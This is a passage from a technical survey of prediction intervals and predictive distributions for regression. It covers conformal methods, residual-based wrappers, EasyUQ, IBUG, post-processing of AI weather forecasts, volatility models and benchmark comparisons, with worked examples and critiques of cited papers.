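|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90% | 25.5 | 16.9 | 22.3 | 12,492 | 453 | 54.5 |
| Split, conformalised quantiles | 90–91% | 12.2 | 14.2 | 21.5 | 7,468 | 295 | 39.6 |
| Left-out trees, plain residuals | 90–91% | 24.8 | 16.4 | 18.7 | 12,358 | 403 | 49.3 |
| Left-out trees, residuals scaled by tree spread | 91–93% | 20.3 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 11,500 | 353 | 39.6 |
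| QOOB | 91–93% | 14.4 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 7,941 | 300 | 37.0 |

Which idea matters more depends on the data. On the concrete data, reusing left-out trees narrowed split conformal intervals by 16%, while using quantiles narrowed them by only 4%. On the blog data, quantiles narrowed them by 52% and left-out trees by 3%. The methods with a $1-2\alpha$ guarantee, which is 80% here, all covered slightly more than the 90% target.

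The results of the quantile methods depend heavily on the level of the quantiles before the correction. For a 90% interval, Gupta and colleagues used the 20% and 80% quantiles, which would cover only 60% of cases if they were accurate, and relied on the correction to widen the intervals. They chose this level because it worked well on these same six datasets, so the table's widths for the quantile methods are slightly optimistic. QOOB also did well on five further datasets. It improved with more trees, up to 400, the most tested, and with 100 or fewer training cases it clearly beat split conformalised quantiles on all six datasets. But it needs a separate prediction from each of the $n$ left-out forests for every new case.

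Intervals can be narrow and have correct marginal coverage even when their width does not vary in the right way, as Gneiting and Raftery's experiment showed. Gupta and colleagues did check conditional coverage on simulated data and found that QOOB reached it with fewer cases than split conformalised quantiles. But the simulation had only one input, which makes local quantiles easy to estimate, and each leaf had to hold at least 40 cases because deeper trees gave intervals that were too wide.

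### Time series

All of these guarantees require the cases to be exchangeable. When only the input distribution changes, weighted conformal prediction can give more weight to residuals from inputs similar to the new ones. Time series usually need a different method, because their errors are dependent and may change in size over time.

EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which Chen Xu and Yao Xie published in 2021, adapts the jackknife+-after-bootstrap to this case. It fits the ensemble only once and computes each training point's residual using the members that weren't trained on that point. It sets the width of the next interval from a window of recent residuals. As outcomes arrive, their residuals replace the oldest ones in the window.

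Suppose the standard deviation of Gaussian errors suddenly doubles. A nominal 90% interval based on the old residuals then covers 59% of outcomes. Coverage recovers to about 81% once half of the window consists of new errors, and to 90% once all of it does. Without exchangeability, coverage is only approximate. The proof requires that the error distribution is stable, that the dependence between errors fades with time, and that the model becomes accurate as the data grow.

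### Conformal predictive systems

A lender who wants the chance of a sale below 360 can't read it off a 95% interval. Conformal predictive systems, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2017, give an answer for every threshold at once. The split version keeps the sign of the calibration residuals and adds each of them to the new prediction, which gives $m$ possible outcomes $C_1,\dots,C_m$. For any threshold $y$, the probability of an outcome at or below it then has a lower and an upper bound:

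$$\Pi_\ell(y)=\frac{\#\{i:C_i<y\}}{m+1},\qquad \Pi_u(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i:C_i\le y\}}{m+1}.$$

If 14 of 99 possible prices lie below 360 and none equals it, the chance of a sale below 360 is between 14% and 15%. The gap exists because the new house is the hundredth case, and it could fall on either side of the threshold. By the rank argument,

$$P\{\Pi_u(Y)\le\alpha\}\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;P\{\Pi_\ell(Y)<\alpha\}\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1},$$

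so the two bounds enclose a distribution with a uniform probability integral transform (PIT). To obtain a single distribution, Mairhöfer and colleagues replace the gap with a random point inside it, which makes the PIT exactly uniform. Two runs on the same house can then give slightly different probabilities.

They state that a calibration set needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ cases, which is 19 for a 95% interval. This is right for absolute residuals and for one-sided intervals. Their own two-sided interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so with signed residuals it is infinite when there are fewer than 39 cases. The difference matters when every leaf of a tree has its own calibration set.

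The full version avoids splitting the data, but it has a complication. One refits the model with each trial value $y$ and compares the new case's signed residual with the others. For the bounds to be distribution functions, they have to rise with $y$. A sufficient condition, the monotonicity condition, is that the new residual minus any other residual always increases in $y$. Ordinary least squares can violate it. Let $h$ be the new case's leverage and $h_i$ the weight of its outcome in the fitted value of case $i$. Raising $y$ by 1 then changes the difference between the two residuals by

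$$1-h+h_i .$$

For an unusual house with $h=0.8$ and $h_i=-0.3$, this is −0.1. The supposed probability of a price below $y$ could then fall as $y$ rises. Since $h_i$ is never below −0.5, the problem can't arise when the leverage is under 0.5. Dividing each residual by the square root of one minus its leverage removes the problem. Similar results exist for kernel regression, but for most other models someone would have to check the condition case by case.

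### Adding residuals to any point forecast

Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025), in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, posted that October, get around the monotonicity condition. They start from the simplest predictive distribution of all, a point forecast with the model's training residuals added to it:

$$G_x(y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{\hat m(x)+\hat e_i\le y\}.$$

The familiar problem with using this directly is that training residuals are too small. On the training data, however, $G$ is perfectly calibrated. At a training case's own outcome, $G$ equals the share of residuals no larger than that case's residual, and over all cases these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

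This extends to a new case by adding the pair $(x,y')$ to the data for every conceivable outcome $y'$, refitting, and computing $G$ each time. The lower bound at $y$ is the smallest value of $G(y)$ over all $y'$, and the upper bound is the largest. When $y'$ is the true outcome, the new case is one of $n+1$ exchangeable cases, so $G$ is calibrated, and it must lie between the bounds. Allen and colleagues print the resulting inequality with the two bounds exchanged. That can't be right, because with 99 calibration residuals the lower bound at the true outcome is zero 1% of the time, so the chance that it is at most 0.5% exceeds 0.5%.

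Splitting the data first keeps the trial value from affecting the fit, and the result is then identical to the conformal predictive system based on the same residuals. This holds for any regression method, and also when the residuals are divided by an estimated scale or transformed by any other increasing function. The familiar method of adding held-out errors to a prediction is therefore a conformal predictive system, apart from the allowance of $1/(m+1)$ for the new case.

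Without a split, the two constructions differ. Allen and colleagues' bounds are always valid distribution functions, whatever the model, but they can be far apart. The calibrated distribution between them depends on the outcome being predicted, so it can't be identified in advance. A user who needs one distribution has to choose another member of the set, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice. If the bounds are never more than 0.01 apart, the choice hardly matters, because any member's PIT is within 0.01 of the calibrated one's. But if the bounds on the chance of a sale below 360 are 5% and 35%, one lender could use 5% and another 35%, and both would be using distributions from a set that carries the guarantee.

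The bounds are nearly useless for ordinary least squares, because an extreme trial value pulls the new prediction toward it. A trial price of a billion dollars moves the whole distribution above any realistic threshold, and minus a billion moves it below, so the lower bound is close to 0 and the upper bound close to 1 everywhere. Allen and colleagues suggest using median regression, which resists outliers, or removing the cases with the largest residuals and refitting.

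They tested this trimmed version on 1,000 samples of 100 cases for each of two relationships, one linear and one curved. The models were least squares and kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits smooth curves. Coverage was close to nominal for intervals from 50% to 95%, though the new method with kernel regression covered somewhat too much at the lower levels. The interval score depended much more on the model than on the construction. Kernel regression clearly beat least squares on the curved data, where the conformal systems had a slight advantage at most levels. The journal version, *Residual distribution predictive systems* (Allen, Pescara and Ziegel, 2026), adds that the new method with kernel regression did best at levels above about 92%. It suggests applications with few data, such as forecasting seasonal weather or the early spread of a new disease.

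Both versions also mention random forests as a possible use. With deep trees and unbounded outcomes, this would fail in the same way as least squares. About 63% of the trees would train on the trial case and reproduce its outcome exactly, so the forest's prediction would move with the trial value without limit. Forest users with enough data should hold out a calibration set, which makes the two constructions identical.

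## Distributions whose width and shape follow the input

Adding held-out residuals to a prediction gives every case a distribution of the same width and shape. In the example with noise standard deviations of 1 and 3, that distribution is wrong for both halves of the data, although past errors would easily show which half is noisier. A wrapper can use this information by fitting a second model to the size of the errors, or by collecting the outcomes of past cases that resemble the new one.

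### A second model for the size of the errors

The two-model method takes four steps:

1. Fit the point predictor $\hat m$ to the training cases.
2. Compute a residual $r_i$ for every case from a model that did not train on it. For a forest, use the out-of-bag (OOB) residuals; for other predictors, use cross-validation.
3. Fit a second regression model $\hat v$ to the squared residuals $r_i^2$, with the same inputs.
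4. For a new input $x$, issue the Gaussian $N(\hat m(x),\hat v(x))$.

Absolute residuals can replace the squared residuals in step 3. The second model then estimates the mean absolute error, which for Gaussian errors is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, so multiplying its output by about 1.25 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. This factor depends on the shape of the error distribution, and is 1.57 for a $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Squared residuals need no factor, but a few extreme errors can dominate the fit, and for that $t$ distribution the squares have infinite variance.

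Squared residuals are noisy even when the errors are Gaussian. The average of $k$ squared residuals then has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 63% for a leaf of five cases and 20% for a leaf of 50. A forest used as the second model therefore needs larger leaves than one that predicts the mean.

The Gaussian in step 4 is optional. The shape of the distribution can instead come from the residuals, each divided by the second model's estimate for that case, again from a fit that left the case out. This assumes that only the scale of the errors changes with the input. Conformal prediction can then correct the coverage of the resulting intervals.

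The second model estimates the mean squared error at $x$, so any bias in the first model adds to the estimated variance. In the earlier example with noise of standard deviation 1, the model's predictions were 2 too low for a fifth of cases. If the inputs identify this group, the second model estimates a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 for it, and the 95% interval is ±4.38. That interval covers 99% of the group's outcomes, far more than the constant-width interval did, but ±1.96 would be enough for 95% coverage if the bias were corrected. The forecast also puts half its probability below the prediction, where only 2% of the group's outcomes fall. A further model fitted to the signed residuals can estimate the bias, as in the two-forest method of Alakuş and colleagues.

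Training residuals do more harm here than in the constant-width method, because they can reverse the pattern that the second model should learn. In least squares with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a training residual has variance $\sigma^2(1-h)$, where $h$ is the leverage of the case, while the error on a new case with the same input has variance $\sigma^2(1+h)$. Training residuals therefore shrink as leverage rises while errors on new cases grow, so the second model would give its narrowest forecasts where those errors are largest.

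### The residual regressor in skpro

The Python library skpro implements the method in its `ResidualDouble` class, which combines any two regressors that follow scikit-learn's conventions. Its tutorial predicts the progression of diabetes, using a random forest for the mean and a linear regression for the residuals. The forecast for one test patient is a Gaussian with mean 158.8 and standard deviation 19.0. For another, the mean is 94.1 and the standard deviation is 11.2.

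These standard deviations are almost certainly far too small. By default, the class computes absolute residuals on the training data because its cross-validation setting, `cv`, is empty. When the tutorial omits the second regressor, the variance is constant and every patient gets a standard deviation of 17.0. A version with linear regression for the mean has an average CRPS of 29.3 on test patients, which for well-calibrated Gaussian forecasts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 52. A standard deviation of 17 would be right only if the forest were three times as accurate as the linear model. If the forest's errors are about as large as the linear model's, the nominal 90% intervals cover roughly 40% of outcomes.

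Passing a cross-validation splitter as `cv` trains the second regressor on out-of-sample residuals. Using linear regression for the residuals carries another risk, because it can predict a negative error size. The class raises such values to a floor of $10^{-10}$ by default, so the forecast for that patient has almost no spread. A second forest avoids this, since its predictions are averages of non-negative numbers.

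### Predictors behind an interface

Some users cannot refit or inspect the model. *Building Uncertainty Models on Top of Black-Box Predictive APIs* (Brando, Torres and colleagues, 2020) considers predictors that return only a number, such as a cloud service or an old in-house system that is too costly to replace. The user needs a record of past predictions and outcomes, along with some inputs, which can differ from the predictor's own. For example, if the inputs to a public forecast of electricity demand are secret, the user can use recent consumption instead. The prediction itself can also be an input.

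Brando and colleagues fit a neural network to these records in three ways. One version keeps the black-box prediction $\hat y$ as the centre of the distribution and learns a scale $\psi(z)$ from the available inputs $z$ by minimising the average of

$$\log\psi(z)+\left(\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\psi(z)}\right)^{\beta}+\log\frac{\Gamma(1/\beta)}{\beta}.$$

The shape parameter $\beta$ is also fitted to the data; $\beta = 1$ gives the Laplace distribution and $\beta = 2$ the Gaussian. Another version predicts the size of the residual directly. The last version predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the signed residual, which allows asymmetric intervals and also corrects for bias.

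With only one fixed predictor, nobody can see how its predictions would change with new training data. Brando and colleagues therefore describe their method as a model of noise alone. But its residuals also contain the predictor's error at each input, so the intervals allow for that error wherever it appears in the records. The user can't separate this error from the noise, or tell how large it is for inputs unlike any on record. The records may also overlap with the provider's training data, which would make the residuals too small without any visible sign.

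A second model trained on one predictor's residuals works only for that predictor. Anyone comparing many candidate forecasters therefore has to train one for each, as Meisenbacher, Taubert and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoPQ*. For electricity grids, they instead train a single invertible neural network, independently of the forecasters, that maps series of outcomes to Gaussian values and back. They pass a point forecast through the network, add Gaussian noise to the result, and map the noisy copies back to get a distribution. Only the amount of noise has to be tuned for each forecaster.

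### Past cases with similar predictions

A second model estimates one number, the scale. Borrowing the outcomes of similar cases gives a whole distribution, as in quantile regression forests, provided there is a good measure of similarity. The level set forecaster of Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, treats two cases as similar if the model predicts nearly the same number for both:

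1. Fit any point predictor and compute its predictions for the training cases.
2. Sort the cases by prediction and fill bins from the lowest upwards, closing each bin once it holds a minimum number of cases. If the last bin is too small, merge it with the one before.
3. For a new case, find the training prediction closest to its own, and use the outcomes in that bin as the predictive distribution.

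If the model predicts 400 for a house and its bin contains 50 sales, the 5% quantile of those 50 prices is the lower end of the 90% interval. When the model is a single decision tree and the minimum bin size is one, the method reduces to a quantile forest with one tree.

Hasson and colleagues prove that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones if the minimum bin size is $(\log n)^2$, about 48 for 1,000 cases and 191 for a million. Besides some technical conditions, the proof requires the point predictor to converge to the true mean, and inputs with nearly equal true means to have nearly equal outcome distributions. The latter condition fails if flats and villas have the same expected price but different noise.

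They tested the method with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on ten datasets. The table gives the sum of the losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles on six of the datasets, with the coverage of the 90% interval in brackets. A lower sum is better, and within a dataset it ranks the methods in the same order as the interval score.

| Data | Level set forecaster | Quantile forest | Constant-width conformal |
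|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments | 0.391 (94.3%) | 0.411 (92.7%) | 0.899 (90.0%) |
| Use of medical services | 0.662 (93.4%) | 0.798 (89.5%) | 1.399 (89.6%) |
| Protein structure | 0.214 (87.6%) | 0.169 (84.4%) | 0.231 (90.0%) |
| Bike rentals | 0.115 (87.7%) | 0.087 (80.5%) | 0.098 (91.2%) |
| Concrete strength | 0.075 (76.7%) | 0.073 (82.5%) | 0.073 (86.9%) |
| Crime in communities | 0.294 (76.2%) | 0.266 (86.7%) | 0.320 (92.5%) |

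The level set forecaster had a lower loss than the conformal intervals on seven of the ten datasets and a lower loss than the quantile forest on six. Its largest gains were on counts of comments and medical visits, where outcomes vary much more when predictions are high. Its coverage fell below 80% on three of the smaller datasets, likely from overfitting, because step 1 uses predictions for training cases. If a model nearly reproduces its training outcomes, the bin around a predicted price of 400 contains only actual prices near 400. Forming the bins from out-of-sample predictions would avoid this.

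Hasson and colleagues also applied the method to a combination of 220 boosted-tree models that won the M5 competition for point forecasts of retail sales. The resulting forecasts for individual products had an average quantile loss of 0.356, which would rank fourth when added to the top five entries in the parallel competition for probabilistic forecasts, whose losses ranged from 0.336 to 0.361. This comparison leaves out forecasts of totals across products and stores, which also counted in the competition.

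### Past cases that share leaves in a boosted model

Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, choose neighbours by the structure of the model. Their method, IBUG, is for boosted trees, whose outputs add up to the prediction. It works as follows:

1. For a new input, count the trees in which each training case falls into the same leaf.
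2. Take the $k$ training cases with the highest counts and compute the variance of their outcomes.
3. Multiply this variance by a constant or add a constant to it, whichever works better on validation data.
4. Issue a Gaussian with the model's prediction as its mean and the corrected variance.

IBUG also chooses $k$ using validation data. The counts resemble the leaf-sharing weights in a forest, but a boosted model's prediction isn't an average of outcomes under those weights, so IBUG uses the neighbours only to estimate the spread.

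Suppose five neighbours sold at 340, 380, 400, 410 and 460. Their prices have a variance of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 39. As in a quantile forest, part of this spread comes from differences that the model has already predicted. If squared errors on the validation data average 60% of the neighbours' variance, step 3 reduces the variance to 922 and the standard deviation to 30. The correction is the same for all inputs, so it fails where the model explains more or less of the variation than usual. In Brophy and Lowd's tests, the correction significantly improved IBUG's CRPS on 13 of 22 datasets and never made it significantly worse.

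NGBoost, PGBM, and CatBoost with uncertainty (CBU) are boosting methods that produce distributions themselves. On CRPS, IBUG beat NGBoost on 17 datasets and lost on 2, beat PGBM on 11 and lost on 2, and beat CBU on 9 and lost on 8. Averaging the outputs of IBUG and CBU gave better results than IBUG alone on 15 datasets and worse results on one, so the two capture partly different information.

IBUG can also fit other distributions to the neighbours' outcomes. On data about the use of medical services, switching to a Weibull distribution gave an average log score of −6.9, while CBU with a Gaussian scored 3.7. A score of −6.9 means the forecast density at the outcome was typically about 1,000 per unit, which is possible only if the density has a sharp spike at a value that occurs often, probably zero here. The density can rise without limit at such a point, so the log score no longer measures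 how useful the forecast is.

Prediction is slow because the method looks up every training case in every leaf that the new case reaches, and a single leaf can hold over half the data. Using only the earliest trees for the counts cut prediction time by a factor of 10 to 100. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until only 1–5% of the trees remained.

### Isotonic regression on forecasts and outcomes

The level set forecaster needs a bin size, and its distributions jump from one bin to the next. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a bin size by assuming that a higher forecast never makes a low outcome more probable. The method is the simplest case of isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced in 2021. It needs only past pairs of forecast $x$ and outcome $y$, and the forecasts can come from a model,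 a simulator or a human expert.

Take five past sales, in thousands of dollars, in order of the forecast:

| Forecast | 320 | 350 | 370 | 410 | 430 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 330 | 390 | 310 | 420 | 400 |

Start with the threshold 310. Only the third house sold at or below it, so the five indicators are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The estimated probability of such a low price must not rise with the forecast, but the third value is higher than the two before it. Averaging the first three removes the violation and gives ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0. At the threshold 330, the indicators are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and averaging the second and third gives 1, ½, ½, 0, 0. The remaining prices complete the table of probabilities:

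| Price at or below | Forecast 320 | Forecast 350 | Forecast 370 | Forecast 410 | Forecast 430 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| 330 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 390 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 420 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a distribution function. A forecast of 350 gives probability ⅓ to a price of 310, ⅙ to 330 and ½ to 390. For a new forecast between two old ones, the method interpolates between their columns, so a forecast of 390 gives a 50% chance of a price at or below 390. With $n$ pairs in order of distinct forecasts, the whole table follows from

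$$\hat F_{x_j}(y)=\min_{k\le j}\;\max_{l\ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbf 1\{y_i\le y\}.$$

The data determine the pools, which differ between thresholds. Among all sets of distributions that respect the order, this one has the lowest CRPS on the past pairs, and the same holds for a large class of other proper scores. The forecasts affect the fit only through their order, so a model that always predicts 50 too low leads to the same distributions as it would without this bias.

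The pairs should come from cases the model was not trained on. If a deep forest nearly reproduces its training prices, sorting the houses by forecast also sorts them by price. EasyUQ then has nothing to average, and every distribution collapses to a single point. Walz and colleagues cite a theorem that allows training the model and fitting EasyUQ on the same data in large samples, but a deep forest may not meet its regularity conditions. OOB predictions avoid the problem. A milder version remains at the ends of the range, where forecasts have few neighbours to pool with. If the highest forecast also has the highest price, EasyUQ gives that price probability one for every new forecast at least as high.

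Under the monotonicity assumption, $P(Y\le y\mid x)$ does not increase with $x$ for any $y$. Strictly, this fails whenever two Gaussian outcome distributions have different standard deviations, because their distribution functions cross. With means of 300 and 400 and standard deviations of 20 and 60, they cross at 250, where both probabilities are only 0.6%, so the violation hardly matters. With means of 400 and 410 and the same standard deviations, they cross at 395, near the middle of both distributions. The true chances of a price below 360 are then 2% and 20%, and EasyUQ would average them to 11% if both forecasts were equally common.

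Walz and colleagues applied the method to forecasts from ECMWF's main weather model, covering temperature worldwide and rain at Frankfurt Airport. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts one to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days | Temperature, 5 days | Rain, 1 day | Rain, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, no distribution | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| Constant-width Gaussian | 0.748 | 1.153 | 1.244 | 1.724 |
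| Conformal system | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.886 | 1.129 |
| EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 1.001 |
| ECMWF ensemble of 51 runs | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.981 |

Temperature errors have much the same distribution whatever the forecast, so EasyUQ had no advantage over the conformal system, whose distributions barely change in width or shape. Rain errors vary with the forecast, since a forecast of no rain is usually right and a forecast of heavy rain is often far off. For rain, the constant-width Gaussian did even worse than the point forecast alone, because it assigns probability to negative amounts on dry days. EasyUQ beat the ensemble one and two days ahead, partly because the ensemble predicts averages over an area and was not corrected for the station.

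Walz and colleagues also applied several wrappers to neural networks on ten benchmark datasets. Because the outcome is often continuous, they used a smoothed version of EasyUQ that replaces the point masses with smooth curves. On the seven datasets with many distinct outcomes, each tested with three network configurations, it had the best or joint best CRPS in 15 of 21 comparisons. The competing methods included deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which need access to the network.

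Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the unsmoothed version. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, they computed the probability integral transform (PIT) for wind speed forecasts on a global grid and for two million simulated cases, and the values clustered at simple fractions such as ½, ⅓ and ⅔. Each probability is an average over a pool, so it equals a whole number divided by the pool size. Any pool of even size can produce ½, but only a pool whose size is divisible by five can produce ⅕, so a fraction's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its denominator. Histograms with 10 to 20 bars hide these clusters, which may be why earlier studies reported good calibration.

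Smoothing removed the spikes but made the PIT histogram uneven in other ways. It barely changed the CRPS, which went from 0.4397 to 0.4395 for wind. Biegert and colleagues also tried connecting the steps of the distribution function with straight lines. In their simulation, this left a roughly flat histogram except at 0 and 1, where outcomes beyond the range of the forecast pile up. They regard the choice of smoothing method as an open problem.

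### What the prediction alone leaves out

EasyUQ and the level set forecaster give the same distribution to any two cases with the same prediction. If a model predicts 400 for both a flat and a villa, both get the same interval. When villa prices are harder to predict, that interval covers flats too often and villas too rarely, just as an interval of constant width does. Checking calibration at each level of the prediction would not reveal this.

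Using only the prediction loses little when the size of the errors follows it, as it does for rain and for counts of medical visits. When one set of inputs drives the mean and another drives the noise, a second model that uses the inputs can do better, given enough data. The prediction-only methods need fewer cases because they have a single input, however many the original model had. If one grouping clearly matters, such as flats and villas, one can fit EasyUQ separately in each group. The general form of isotonic distributional regression also accepts several variables with a partial order, and Henzi and colleagues used this to improve on the single-forecast version for the Frankfurt rain data.

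### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can estimate uncertainty by learning from past errors or by running an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Ensembles take less computation now that neural networks have begun to replace physical simulation. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (Bülte, Horat and colleagues, 2024) compares both approaches on Pangu-Weather, a network that returns a single forecast. It evaluates wind, temperature and pressure-level forecasts over Europe in 2022, up to about a week ahead.

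They generated the starting conditions in three ways. The simplest adds independent random noise to the observed state of the atmosphere. Another adds the scaled difference between two past states from the same month in different years, which preserves physical relations between variables. The third uses the perturbed starting states of the ECMWF ensemble. They compared these methods with EasyUQ and a neural network that predicts the parameters of a distribution, both trained on forecasts and outcomes from 2018–2021.

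With such methods, Pangu-Weather improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for up to five days ahead. When the network is run from perturbed starting states, every run shares the network's errors, so the spread reflects only uncertainty about the starting state. Past errors reflect both sources of uncertainty, but EasyUQ averages over days with the same forecast, whether the weather was easy or hard to predict. The spread of the perturbed runs can differ between those days. Perturbed runs also produce coherent maps, while post-hoc methods treat each place and variable separately. The earlier ECMWF results fit this account, since EasyUQ on one run came close to the 51-run ensemble for temperature three days ahead but fell further behind at five.

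*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) applies EasyUQ to rainfall forecasts over Africa from GraphCast, another network that returns a single forecast. Citing earlier studies, the paper says the resulting score is probably too optimistic at short lead times, because the fit may use information a forecaster wouldn't have had, and too pessimistic at long ones, where a real ensemble can reflect the evolving weather. For systems that already issue ensembles, applying EasyUQ to the ensemble mean worked better than using all the members.

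Newer networks produce ensembles themselves, but researchers still correct these ensembles using past errors. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) finds that statistically correcting the output of AI weather models gives accurate probabilistic forecasts. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction and EMOS, the regression on ensemble mean and variance, to three such systems. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) uses EMOS and quantile regression to correct wind forecasts from ECMWF's physical and machine-learned ensembles.

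### Changing volatility in time series

In financial series, the size of recent errors is often the best guide to the size of the next one. Suppose each value is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1+0.5x^2$, where $x$ is the previous value. The long-run variance is 2, so a constant 95% interval based on a Gaussian with that variance is ±2.77. This interval covers 99% of outcomes after a value of 0, but only 64% after a value of 4, when the variance is 9.

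Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, published in June, adapt the two-model method to this setting. It works with any forecaster of the mean:

1. Fit the forecaster to the series and compute its residuals $\zeta_t$.
2. Fit a second forecaster to $\log\zeta_t^2$, using recent values of the same quantity as inputs. Half its output, exponentiated, is the estimated volatility.
3. Divide each residual by its estimated volatility and store the result.
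4. To simulate the next value, draw a stored residual, multiply it by the current volatility forecast and add it to the mean forecast. Feed the simulated value and error back into both models to continue the path.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The simulated values at each horizon form its predictive distribution.

The logarithm keeps the estimated volatility positive but biases it. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, the logarithm of the squared noise averages −1.27 instead of 0, so the estimated volatility is only 0.53 times the true one. A true volatility of 2 is estimated as 1.06. This bias cancels, as any constant factor would, because step 3 divides by the estimate and step 4 multiplies by it. In the example, the stored residuals have a standard deviation of 1.89 instead of 1, and multiplying them by 1.06 restores the true volatility of 2.

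The method assumes that the scaled residuals are independent draws from one distribution, which can have any shape. Wang and colleagues prove that the stored residuals recover this distribution if both fitted models converge to the true functions and the volatility stays above some positive level. However, they use residuals from the training data, which overfitting can make too small, so residuals from backtests would be safer. If the mean forecaster shrinks all its training errors by a third, the stored residuals and the simulated paths are too narrow by a third.

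They compared ProbRes with three other methods, all applied to the same forecasters. The table gives the results for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, on exchange rates, share returns and electricity use. The interval score is computed for 95% intervals and scaled by the typical change in the series.

| Method | Exchange rates: CRPS | Interval score | Share returns: CRPS | Interval score | Electricity: CRPS | Interval score |
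|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 0.015 | 38.0 | 0.817 | 5.49 | 0.065 | 8.38 |
| Conformalised quantiles | 0.015 | 30.5 | 0.833 | 5.33 | 0.166 | 17.2 |
| Bootstrap of unscaled errors | 0.017 | 40.7 | 0.826 | 5.61 | 0.057 | 7.99 |
| ProbRes | 0.010 | 20.8 | 0.816 | 5.22 | 0.054 | 7.60 |

With two more complex forecasters as well, ProbRes had the best or joint best CRPS in all nine combinations and the best interval score in seven. Some margins are small, though. On share returns, where one would expect volatility to matter most, its CRPS of 0.816 is within the margin of error of quantile regression's 0.817. The quantile methods were also trained only on the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so their 95% intervals had to be extrapolated, and their interval scores probably understate how well they can perform. The bootstrap comparison is cleaner because it isolates the effect of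 scaling the errors.

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues added 1% of the dataset's standard deviation to all future outcomes. The CRPS rose by about 0.1% on share returns, but with DLinear it rose by about 18% on exchange rates and by more than half on electricity, from 0.054 to 0.083. They call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for share returns but not for the other two datasets. Scaling the errors handles changes in volatility that resemble past ones, but even a small shift in the mean adds directly to the forecast error and leaves the distribution centred in the wrong place.

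## Comparative tests on random splits and beyond the training range

People who propose a method usually test it against a few similar methods. Broader comparisons test many kinds of method under one protocol, and most split the data at random into training and test cases. Conformal calibration does very well in these tests, but a 2026 benchmark shows that it quickly stops doing well when the test cases lie outside the range of the training data.

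### Random splits of ten datasets

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) compared eight models on ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases. Six of the models produce intervals themselves: an exact and an approximate Gaussian process, a deep ensemble, two networks with random dropout and a network that predicts quantiles. Split conformal prediction added constant-width intervals to the other two, a plain neural network and a random forest. The target was 90% coverage, and each model ran on 50 random splits with 20% of the cases held out for testing.

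Without calibration, coverage varied widely between models and datasets. Some intervals were much too narrow and others needlessly wide. After conformal calibration on half of the training cases, coverage clustered around 90% for every model. No model was best overall. Calibrated versions often gave the narrowest intervals among those with adequate coverage. However, a model that already had the right coverage without calibration tended to give narrower intervals when trained on all the data.

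Calibrating on a quarter of the training cases instead of half narrowed the intervals by 7% on average and left coverage about the same. When Dewolf and colleagues calibrated on the same cases they used for training, coverage fell sharply for some models, as expected when residuals are too small.

Some intervals had the right coverage but were too wide to be useful. The deep ensemble and one dropout network gave intervals about a hundred times wider than other models did on two datasets with extremely skewed outcomes, the numbers of comments on Facebook and on blogs. Both models learn a Gaussian variance, which a few huge outcomes can inflate. Huge outcomes that make up less than 10% of cases need not widen the intervals from quantile and conformal methods.

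Dewolf and colleagues suggest dividing each average interval width by the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles of all outcomes, which is the width a forecaster could achieve without any inputs. On the Facebook data this distance is only 0.86 standard deviations, so intervals that look narrow may be little better than this baseline. On a dataset about school pupils, the models' intervals were barely narrower than the baseline.

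### What a random split leaves untested

Splitting the data at random makes the training, calibration and test cases exchangeable, whatever the dataset. Split conformal prediction is then guaranteed to reach its target marginal coverage, apart from sampling error, so coverage near a 90% target confirms that the software works but adds little to the proof. Interval widths are informative, and so is the coverage of methods without a guarantee.

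Suppose a bank has five years of house sales, holds out a random fifth for testing, fits a model to the rest and uses it in the sixth year. If prices rise by 10% that year, houses predicted to sell for $400,000 will sell for $40,000 more on average. With an error standard deviation of $40,000, the 95% intervals will cover only 83% of these sales. The test on the random split would not reveal this, because the training set includes sales from the same months as every test sale.

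### Seven engineering datasets and three degrees of shift

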